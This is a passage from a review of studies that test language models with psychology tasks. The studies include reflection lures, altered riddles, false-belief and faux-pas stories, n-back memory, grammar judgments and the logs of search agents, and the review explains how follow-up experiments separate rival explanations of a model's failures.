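| 3. Doubling | A bat colony doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. When is the cave half full? | After 59 days | After 30 days |

These are some of the results ("other" covers every remaining wrong answer, including evasive ones and nonsense):

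| | Correct | Lure | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 Davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

Babbage and Curie were equally accurate, but Curie gave the lure more than four times as often. All but one of their correct answers were to number-series questions, which a model can get right by repeating the most common number in the question. Both models tended to do this on other questions too, so their correct answers were probably accidental.

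Davinci-003 was more capable than either model, yet a third as accurate. A model has to understand a question fairly well before the lure can mislead it, and at this stage better understanding led to more lure answers than people give. These answers suddenly became rare with ChatGPT.

Three-way scoring also changes how one reads an experiment on step-by-step reasoning. When Hagendorff and his co-authors told Davinci-003 to use algebra, its accuracy rose only from 5% to 28%. But lure answers fell from 80% to 29%, while other errors rose from 15% to 43%. The instruction mostly stopped the model from taking the shortcut, but it then often made other mistakes in solving the problem. When they told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, accuracy fell from 95% to 88% and lure answers rose from 0% to 10%.

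Written reasoning is only part of the explanation, because the ChatGPT models still solved most of the questions without it. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that their success came from training with human feedback or exposure to similar questions. Exposure can have a large effect. Davinci-003's accuracy on number-series questions rose from 2% to 92% after two solved examples, and on bat-and-ball questions from 0% to 78% after 30. A model can learn the bat-and-ball formula, (total − difference)/2, without becoming more reflective.

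They also used 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a hidden false assumption and require no arithmetic. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people tend to answer two, although Noah built the Ark. Falling for an illusion is evidence of a shortcut only if the model knows the relevant fact, so after each such answer the researchers reset the model and asked for the fact directly. If the model didn't know it, they moved the answer to "other". Davinci-003 still fell for 72% of the illusions, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly. The illusions are much more varied than the arithmetic questions, so a memorized formula is less likely to explain this improvement.

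### Errors that people do not make

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models 12 reasoning tasks from psychology, ten times each. They scored every answer for correctness and for human likeness, which gives a grid with four cells. A correct answer counted as human-like if the reasoning was sound, and a wrong answer counted as human-like if it matched the bias that the task was designed to show. Converted to numbers of answers out of 120, their results were:

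| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Wrong, human bias | Wrong in another way | No answer | Share of errors that were human-like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 5 | 26 | 53 | 1 | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 14 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 22% |
| Bard | 43 | 28 | 10 | 39 | 0 | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 66 | 12 | 15 | 26 | 1 | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 23 | 20 | 73 | 1 | 22% |
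| Llama 2 13B | 6 | 23 | 4 | 84 | 3 | 5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 18 | 6 | 0 | 46 | 50 | 0% |

Most errors were of a kind that the psychological literature does not describe, such as a miscalculation or a final answer that contradicted the model's own correct reasoning. Lures made up 33% of GPT-3.5's errors here, close to the 37% (15 of every 41) for ChatGPT-3.5 in the other study, so the two studies largely agree about the model family they share. The other study found a much higher share for Davinci-003, at 84% (80 of every 95). Strongly humanlike errors were typical of the larger GPT-3 models and less so of later ones.

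But the grid probably exaggerates how much the models differ from people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi took the typical human answers from earlier publications and tested no people. They classed correct answers with faulty reasoning as not human-like, but people also reach right answers for bad reasons. The models were also inconsistent. In the Linda problem, a description of a woman tempts people to judge that she is more likely to be both a bank clerk and a feminist than to be a bank clerk. GPT-4 got this right in six of ten attempts.

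### When beliefs interfere with logic

Sometimes a question's subject matter, rather than its numbers, prompts the wrong answer. Suppose that all students read and some readers write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be other people. Many people accept the argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept it if "write essays" becomes "are professors", although the logic is the same. People reason better when their beliefs agree with the logic than when they conflict with it, which psychologists call a *content effect*.

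To detect the effect, researchers combine valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. With equal numbers of each combination, someone who judged each argument only by whether its conclusion was believable would get half of them wrong. Every error would be on a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion or an invalid argument with a believable one.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested people and models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on newly written problems of this kind. People and all the models judged arguments more accurately when belief and logic agreed. The most common error for both was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable.

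The Wason selection task gave a less clear-cut result. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it, whereas nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. They do much better with a realistic rule, such as "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21."

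Lampinen and colleagues required people and models to choose exactly two cards, so there were six possible answers, five of them wrong. Realistic rules helped both groups, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models. The models chose the two matching cards less often than people did, and more often chose a card like the F, which is irrelevant to the rule. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, which adjusted the probability a model gave each answer for how likely that answer was in general. Without the adjustment, some models' errors looked more human, so the difference in errors is less well established than the similarity in accuracy.

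Lampinen and colleagues suggest that, if the models did not copy the content effects from people's writing, they may have developed them independently, because most text describes believable situations and expecting such situations improves predictions.

### Tests built from students' misconceptions

Physics teachers use a similar design in concept inventories, multiple-choice tests whose wrong options express common misconceptions. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 21 questions about relative motion, with 30 attempts at each question. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students.

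The models did not share the students' misconceptions. GPT-5.2 made errors on 11 questions. Its most common wrong answer matched the students' on only four of these, and it chose that answer in at most 20% of its attempts. On the other seven, it chose its most common wrong answer in 23% to 100% of attempts.

To find out why, Tufino and colleagues had each model describe the picture, work through the physics, and then choose an answer. They classified a wrong description as a visual error, wrong physics as a reasoning error, and an answer that did not follow from the model's own reasoning as a coordination error. Visual errors were the most common. All of Flash's wrong answers came from misreading the picture, while GPT-5.2 made errors of all three kinds.

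In one question, Alice passes on a boat while a drone flies straight across the river. Is the drone's speed, as seen by Alice, greater than its speed as seen from a bridge? About 84% of the students correctly said that it is. GPT-5.2 answered in all 30 attempts that one cannot tell without knowing the speeds. If v is the drone's speed, u the boat's speed and θ the angle between their directions, the speed that Alice sees is

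√(v² + u² − 2uv cos θ)

When θ is 90°, the last term vanishes and the result is always greater than v. But GPT-5.2 had misread the drawing and described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction. The result can then be larger or smaller than v, and one needs the speeds to tell which. The model's physics was correct for the drawing it described, but a teacher who saw only the chosen option would have diagnosed a misunderstanding of relative velocity.

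The kind of error also gave some indication of whether reasoning would fix it. GPT-5.2 had its reasoning mode switched off in the main test, while the Gemini models had theirs on. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2's average rose to 85–86%. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on a question about a pendulum in free fall, where its errors had been in the physics, and stayed near zero on the drone question, where they had been mostly visual. But accuracy also rose from 7% to 90% on a question about a liquid on a slope, where most errors had been visual too.

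Tufino and colleagues stress that a model's errors cluster on one wrong option while students' errors are spread out. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because it is between 30 attempts by one model and single attempts by 267 students. One student who answered the same question 30 times would probably repeat the same mistake too.

### Questions that models have seen before

Leaked answers are a particular concern for the best-known inventories and reflection questions, which have been on the internet for years. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about switching doors in a game show, in nine of ten attempts at the classic version. GPT-4 also solved the classic Wason task nine times out of ten but a version that people find easier only six times, as one might expect if the classic text was familiar.

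People remember the questions too. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave 473 adults an established four-question reflection test. Depending on the question, 41% to 75% of participants had already seen it. They gave the lure in 34.4% of answers to unfamiliar questions and 15.7% of answers to familiar ones. People who have seen such puzzles may also differ in other ways, but memorization is clearly present on both sides of a comparison between models and people.

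The easiest remedy is to change the numbers. Hagendorff and colleagues generated their bat-and-ball and number-series questions automatically, so a model could not just recall the answer "5 cents". It could still recall the method, and in the experiment with solved examples, a few examples were enough for that.

Entirely new questions protect better against models already knowing the answers, but they are hard to write. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) requires each question to have an answer that seems obvious but is wrong, to have a single correct answer reachable by reflection, and to differ substantially from published questions. Weatherhead and colleagues used a second test that they describe as newly assembled, but its companion paper, *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), explains that the questions came from trick questions already available online. A model may therefore already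 know the puzzles. It could not have seen how people answer them as a test, which matters if the aim is to imitate people.

An unpublished test, such as the relativity inventory, protects best against recall of specific questions, but only until someone publishes it. Its physics is also still standard textbook material. New tests also have undiscovered faults. The English translation of one question used the word "comoving", and GPT-5.2 got it wrong in 97% of attempts. When Tufino and colleagues changed the word to "attached", GPT-5.2 got it right in 80%.

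Another approach uses memorization instead of avoiding it. Researchers edit a famous puzzle so that its answer changes, which makes the memorized answer the lure. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and the only explanation needed is that Monday is three days after Friday.

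| | Original riddles, correct | Edited riddles, correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models and the people made opposite kinds of errors. On the edited riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more of a riddle a model could recite, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. This makes memorization a much better explanation for the errors than a general tendency to give clever answers.

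The people in the study read the same words as the models and mostly gave the plain answer. This weakens a possible defense of the models, that "How is this possible?" suggests a puzzle and that a reader might take the edited version for a misprint.

Other researchers have found the same error with different problems. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were almost perfect on the originals, but on the altered puzzles they did worse than people and often reproduced a solution that no longer fitted. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a Monty Hall problem changed so that switching doors is wrong, and several models still recommended switching. The same study disguised other famous problems without changing their logic, which often lowered accuracy, although some of the stronger models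 still recognised the originals.

Failure rates in such studies depend on how the researchers chose their puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), writers editing a puzzle to make it trivial were instructed to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try another edit if the models did not. A collection made this way proves that the error exists, but it can't show how common it is.

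### Whether newer models still fall for lures

Recent models have largely stopped giving the lures that catch people. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reused Hagendorff and colleagues' 150 questions on Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each listed option without writing out any reasoning. Jev chose the correct answer 99% of the time and the lure 1%. The questions have been public since 2023, so Jev may have trained on them. Yang and colleagues also made control versions in which the intuitive answer is correct. Jev got 96% of these right, so it had not merely learned to avoid answers that look obvious. But its task was easier than that of the people in the original study, who had to produce an answer. With four options listed, one can check which price for the ball gives a total of 110 cents.

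Weatherhead and colleagues tried to bring the lures back. They had models play the parts of people with different levels of reflection, and gave them the eight questions from their two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 471 people in each of four runs and answered every question correctly, whatever level of reflection the prompt specified. Other models did give lures, at rates that depended on whether they reasoned before answering:

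| Model | Lures, reasoning on | Lures, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Reasoning increased these errors severalfold in two of the models, whereas it should have reduced ordinary mistakes. This suggests that the models worked out what an unreflective person would say. The correlation between scores on the two tests supports this interpretation. In people it is only 0.36, because someone can fall for one lure and see through the next. In the three models for which Weatherhead and colleagues could calculate it, it was between 0.88 and 0.97, as if each character had been assigned to fail or pass both tests.

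Lures still work in less familiar tasks. Yang and colleagues had Jev play simple games against a rational opponent, with every payoff visible. The lure was the move with the highest average payoff, which would be best against an opponent who moved at random. When a different move was correct, Jev chose the correct move in 28% to 37% of games, depending on how many steps of reasoning about the opponent the game required. It chose the lure in 53% to 71% of games. A player choosing at random among the three moves would be right about as often as Jev, but would choose the lure only a third of the time.

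Models that reason at length have also answered a famous puzzle instead of the one in the prompt. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes models that dismissed an altered condition as a typing or translation error, then added needless complications to their reasoning. It is less clear how often the newest reasoning models do this. Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine of their models without extended reasoning, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read most of the edited riddles as written.

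## Follow-up experiments that separate explanations of a failure

A lure works because the researcher knows beforehand which wrong answer the shortcut produces. Often there is no such answer, and several explanations fit the same mistake. Researchers then need a second experiment, which they design in three steps:

1. List the explanations that would account for the failure.
2. Find a new condition in which these explanations predict different answers.
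3. Run it and see which prediction holds.

Replacing "comoving" with "attached" in the relativity inventory was a small experiment of this kind, because the change should have helped GPT-5.2 only if it had trouble with the word rather than the physics.

### GPT-4 and the faux pas

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) applied the design to *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B, along with 1,907 people, 250 of whom took the main set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on every test except one about faux pas, which are remarks that unintentionally hurt someone.

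In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Test-takers must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and only "no" counts as correct. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but often answered that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. Across all the stories, only two of 349 responses were that the speaker did know.

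Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations and asked a new question, whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know:

| Explanation | Predicted response to the new question |
| --- | --- |
| Failure of inference: the model cannot work out what the speaker knows | It does not produce the right answer even as a possibility |
| "Buridan's ass": it thinks of several explanations but cannot rank them | It presents them as equally plausible |
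| "Hyperconservatism": it knows which is likelier but will not commit itself | It answers that the speaker probably did not know |

GPT-4 answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5 also improved, although it still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases. Because the new question lists both possibilities, these results cannot show that GPT-4 would have produced the right one unaided. However, both models had sometimes mentioned the right one when answering the original question.

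LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, had beaten people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 runs. Every story contained a faux pas, so a model that always assumed the speaker didn't know would get full marks. That could also explain GPT-4's perfect score on the new question. To test this, Strachan and colleagues wrote six more stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was an awkward boy at school and wrote poetry, meets a former classmate, Amanda, at a reunion. In the first ending, she complains about an awkward boy who wrote poetry, which suggests that she has not recognised him. In the second, she asks where the bar is, which suggests nothing either way. In the third, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she has recognised him.

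Both GPT models changed their answers with the ending in the same directions as people. LLaMA2-70B said "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, but its answers did not differ reliably between the neutral remark and the one that implied knowledge. The models and people also said whether anyone in the story had said something they should not have:

| Ending | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
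| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faux pas | 83.6% yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 19.3% | 15.5% | 71.1% | 100% |
| Knowledge implied | 30.1% | 27.8% | 87.8% | 100% |

LLaMA2-70B found an offence even in a question about the bar, which is good evidence that it was not using the story to detect offence. The evidence that it was biased towards attributing ignorance is weaker. When the neutral and knowledge-implied endings were compared, the data were only about 1.8 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one (Bayes factor 0.56). LLaMA2-70B also distinguished the faux pas from the neutral ending, so the bias cannot be the whole explanation.

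GPT-4 remained cautious when asked only which explanation was more likely. It answered that it could not tell in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral ending and 17 of 90 responses to the ending that implied knowledge. People did so in 28 of 303 and 0 of 298 responses, respectively. Strachan and colleagues suggest that training meant to stop GPT models from making things up also made them less likely to commit to an answer, but none of their experiments tested this.

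### Small changes to false-belief stories

In a false-belief task, the reader must predict what a person who lacks some of the reader's information will think. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 solved these tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

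Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that Sam no longer had a good reason to believe the label:

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
| --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

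Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply. This argument requires the altered question to test the same ability as the original, and Ullman acknowledges that some of the failures may come from misunderstanding the physical scene. It is also hard to maintain that anyone with a theory of mind would pass, because when Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, the people failed on half of the alterations.

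Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models fail. They used 14 stories like this one: Anna finds a transparent container full of ice cream, reads its "jam" label, and is delighted. Does she love eating ice cream or jam? They wrote new versions that each stated one thing a reader would normally infer, and collected 20 answers per story from each model.

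| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the container is "transparent") | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| The container is "see-through" | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54.3% | 89.6% |

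Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4's initial score shows that it strongly favoured the label rather than answering at random. Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. The large improvement came from adding to the story that Anna recognised the contents.

That sentence also put more words between the label and the question, and it mentioned Anna's state of mind. Pi and colleagues tested whether these changes explained the higher accuracy by giving GPT-4 two further versions. When Anna looked and recognised what the label said, accuracy was 27.1%. When she "visualizes" the contents, it was 55.7%. Both are above the original 20.4%, so distance and the mention of a mental state may each contribute something. Together they could account for about half of the rise to 89.6%, but the rest seems to depend on Anna recognising the contents.

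Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match surface patterns but lacks a robust theory of mind, because inferring that Anna recognises what she sees is arguably part of that ability. Someone who regards this inference as general knowledge about containers would judge GPT-4 more favourably on the same results. The version that GPT-4 answered correctly says that Anna has recognised the ice cream, so the model only has to connect her delight with something she is known to have seen. This shows that GPT-4 can use a stated belief, but not that it can infer one.

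### Limited memory or the wrong task

In the n-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. Psychologists use the task to measure working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it. Gong and colleagues gave the task to GPT-3.5 in 2024. The model's performance fell sharply as n rose from 1 to 3, and they concluded that it had a memory limit of about three items, much like people's.

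Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, considered another possibility, that the models were doing a different task. They had each model name the earlier letter as well as answer whether it matched the current one. If the letters are t, z, t, the correct 2-back response to the third letter is that t and t are identical. A model doing the 1-back task will instead output that t and z are different. Naming z is an error signature because it shows that the model used the previous letter, which "different" alone would not show.

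Each model worked through 50 sequences of 24 letters for each value of n, with a full worked example before each sequence. All the models named the right letter essentially every time in the 1-back task. On the harder versions they differed enormously:

| Model | 2-back, right letter | 3-back, right letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 36% |
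| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 93% |

With 2-back instructions, Qwen named the immediately preceding letter almost throughout. Hu and Lewis then gave it short practice sequences and corrected each mistake, as an experimenter would with a confused participant. In ten rounds, Qwen never gave two fully correct answers in a row. They conclude that it did not understand the task. But a model that could hold only the latest letter in memory would make the same errors, and corrections would not help it either. Even the weakest models improved when the answer format had them recite all the recent letters. This doesn't separate the two explanations, because reciting both makes the task clearer and reduces the load on memory.

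The evidence from Gemma is stronger. Gemma usually began with the right task but had drifted towards 1-back answers by about halfway through the sequence. The 2-back task never requires remembering more than two letters, so a fixed memory limit does not explain why a model starts well and then gets worse. Hu and Lewis suspected that Gemma was following its own earlier mistakes, so they replaced its first answers with ones they had written. The more 1-back answers they put in, the more Gemma favoured 1-back answers afterwards. Correct answers had much less influence on what followed. GPT-3.5 performed at about Gemma's level, so its supposed memory limit may also be largely a failure to keep to the task.

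Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 57% of the time in the 10-back task, and 72% of the time when it first saw worked examples of every easier version. So not all language models are limited to about three items. But Llama's accuracy fell steadily as n rose, and misunderstanding the instructions is unlikely to have caused that decline. Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding accounts for part of the poor performance they studied.

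### The dispute over grammar judgments

Researchers similarly disagree about whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models (davinci2, davinci3 and ChatGPT), "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight features of grammar. Each model judged every sentence ten times.

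The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. Because half of the sentences were grammatical, these two kinds of figure are enough to calculate how often each model accepted each kind of sentence. If h is the share of grammatical sentences it accepted and f the share of ungrammatical ones, then

h + f = 2 × share of "yes" answers

h − f = 2 × accuracy − 1

| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Grammatical accepted (h) | Ungrammatical accepted (f) |
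| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69.0% | 51.0% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 94.7% | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |

The model davinci3 accepted nearly every sentence, so it scored very well on grammatical sentences but distinguished them from ungrammatical ones no better than the other models did. The models were also inconsistent. In ten judgments of the same sentence, a model gave its less common answer 1.84 times on average. The 80 people who took the test were more consistent and far better at rejecting ungrammatical sentences.

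Dentella and colleagues expected critics to say that the models had not understood the question. They reply that the models would have issued a warning if they could not do the task. This is unconvincing, since Qwen kept naming the wrong letter without any warning. They also argue, more convincingly, that if critics can dismiss any failed test as unsuitable for models, nothing could count against the claim that models have humanlike language abilities.

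Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that a speaker can know a language without being able to say what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each of the 80 sentences with a version that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two. A model passes if

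log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence) > 0

A pair is necessary because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. A long, grammatical sentence full of rare words can be less probable than a short, ungrammatical one.

By this measure, the models scored at or near 100% on everything except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired won was stolen". People were right only 47.1% of the time on those sentences. The probability differences also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. (They are negative because people accepted a sentence less often when the model found it more surprising than its partner.)

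Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had classed sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted them. Some people also treat "themselves" as a singular pronoun. Such answers may reflect real differences in how people speak. If so, calling them mistakes understates how well people know their own language.

The models had given free answers, while people had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, so Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instruction as people. This removed the bias towards accepting sentences in davinci3 but not in davinci2, and both models stayed near chance. The bias in davinci3 therefore depended on how the question was asked, but removing it did not make the model's judgments accurate. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed people, even by the original answer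 key.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that Hu and colleagues replaced a judgment about one sentence with a comparison between two. This accurately describes the probability measure, but it does not address the result with the human prompt. The probabilities show that davinci3 had learned many regularities of English grammar, even though its answers were too unreliable to use for checking a sentence.

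### Demands of the test itself

Interpreting the phrase "grammatically correct" is an *auxiliary demand*, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Developmental psychologists often argue about such demands, because a young child may fail a reasoning test by forgetting part of a long question. Turning a sum into a story adds an auxiliary demand, reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

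Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured each of four abilities in two ways. For analogies between patterns of digits and for reflection questions, the model either wrote an answer or chose among given ones, which Hu and Frank considered less demanding. For grammar and word prediction, the model either answered a question about language or had its probabilities read off directly. For the tasks scored as right or wrong, they compared the two methods by

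demand gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

where a is accuracy on the less demanding version and b accuracy on the more demanding one. A model that scores 80% and 50% has a gap of 1.39. One that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.75.

The gap between scores on more and less demanding tests was smaller in larger models for analogies, grammar and word prediction. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, throughout its training, and found that it showed ability earlier on the less demanding tests of analogy and word prediction. Failure on a demanding test is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability in a small model than in a large one.

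Part of the gap may come from guessing. Random guessing gives the correct answer half the time when there are two options, but almost never when the model must write its own answer. On the reflection questions, which came from Hagendorff and colleagues' study, the options were the correct answer and the lure. Small models slightly favored the correct answer over the lure, but the answer they were most likely to write was neither. On these questions, the gap did not shrink reliably with model size. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because both versions offered two choices, but its result was only just significant (p = 0.046).

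### Which results hold for newer models

Two studies from 2025 tested whether models tend to say "yes". *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found the bias on ordinary logic questions, but models leaned towards "no" on questions about what is necessarily true. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In English, rewording a neutral choice between A and B as a yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Neither study repeated Dentella and colleagues' experiment, but together they make a general yes-bias in language models unlikely.

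*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) shows that an apparent failure can come from how the answers were scored. Two people rescored models' free answers from an earlier comprehension test and found the original scoring too harsh or wrong for 25% of the answers.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the theory-of-mind and n-back figures are no newer. Strachan and colleagues collected their models' answers in 2023, and Hu and Lewis used models released by 2024. The false-belief dispute continues, and the 2026 review *Understanding Large Language Models* repeats that spelling out the missing inferences removes many of the errors. But we can infer little from GPT-4's error rates about how often a 2026 model would make these errors.

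### Explanations missing from the list

Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, gives 14 rules for running cognitive tests on models. Several of them help researchers to draw up a better list of explanations:

- Consider what other strategies could produce the answer, and include control conditions that would expose them.
- Test people on the same items, under similar conditions, instead of assuming that they would pass.
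- Use several different tests of an ability before concluding that a model has it.
- Do not assume that a model and a person who get the same answer reached it in the same way.

Ivanova's main example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of everyday knowledge. A typical question says that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it's too small, and asks what is too small. By 2020, models scored above 90%. Elazar and colleagues then removed the first half of each sentence, leaving only "because it's too small", which doesn't indicate whether the answer is the trophy or the suitcase. Models still did better than chance, so some of their success came from associations between words. The test's creators had warned about such associations from the start, but Ivanova notes that more than 10% of the original questions could be solved using them.

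Some explanations are hard to think of because no theory of how models understand people would suggest them. Ullman first reported that making the bag transparent also changed what GPT-3.5 said Sam loved eating. He later found that his prompt had contained a double space before one sentence. With a single space, the model favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%.

Ruling out two explanations supports a third only over those two, since there may be others. Pi and colleagues accept that they tried seven of an unlimited number of possible changes and that something else may explain why the last one worked. GPT-4's failure on the faux pas test also has at least one other possible explanation. The question about what Lisa knew came right after a comprehension question about the events of the story, so GPT-4 may have treated it as another question about what the text states. It would then have answered "unclear"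 at first and correctly once the question asked what was likely, just as a cautious model would. The uncertain answers in the later experiment fit caution better, but they don't rule out a misreading of the original question. Repeating the original test without the comprehension question would help separate the two explanations, because a model that had only misread the last question should then commit to an answer more often.

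## Recording where a multi-step agent goes wrong

When a model answers a single question, researchers have little to study besides the answer, so they usually need another experiment to choose between explanations for a failure. An *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a search engine, also leaves a log of those steps, which researchers can use to rule out some explanations.

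Suppose an agent has to find out who directed a festival and names the wrong person, although a document in the collection gives the right name. The document may never have appeared in the agent's search results, it may have appeared without the agent opening it, or the agent may have opened it and still given the wrong name. All three cases lower an accuracy score equally, but better search queries would help only in the first.

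Finding the faulty step in a real log is laborious. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a run may have hundreds of steps but fail because of a single early decision. Judging long logs with a language model is expensive and can be unreliable, and human labels are costly and often ambiguous. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, avoid much of this work by generating the documents themselves, so a program can identify which answer each one supports.

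### Invented worlds with labelled documents

Xiao and Yu created 1,000 "worlds", each with a question and 19 to 29 documents about made-up people and events, which a model can't know from its training. Hidden labels record each document's role. The agent can search by keyword, which returns up to three titles with snippets, or open a document in full. Both actions count towards a fixed limit. The researchers tested ten models from five companies, with separate worlds for anchoring, sunk cost and confirmation bias.

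Each test runs the same model on the same worlds under two conditions and calculates a *paired contrast*:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ [Z(w, h₁) − Z(w, h₀)]

The sum is over n worlds. Z is 1 if the outcome of interest (such as a wrong name) occurred in world w and 0 otherwise, and h₁ and h₀ are the two conditions. A world adds 1 if the outcome occurred only under h₁, subtracts 1 if it occurred only under h₀, and adds nothing in other cases. A question that is hard under both conditions cancels out, so the contrast measures the effect of the condition rather than the difficulty of the questions.

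### The order of the search results

In one world, the agent must say who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contains one document naming Ines Ashdown (the correct answer), one naming Maren Morrow and one on something else. Only the order of the Ashdown and Morrow documents changes. Each order is therefore a *matched control* for the other, a comparison condition that differs from the test condition only in the factor under study. If the researchers had instead added a misleading document, they could not have separated the effect of its position from that of its content.

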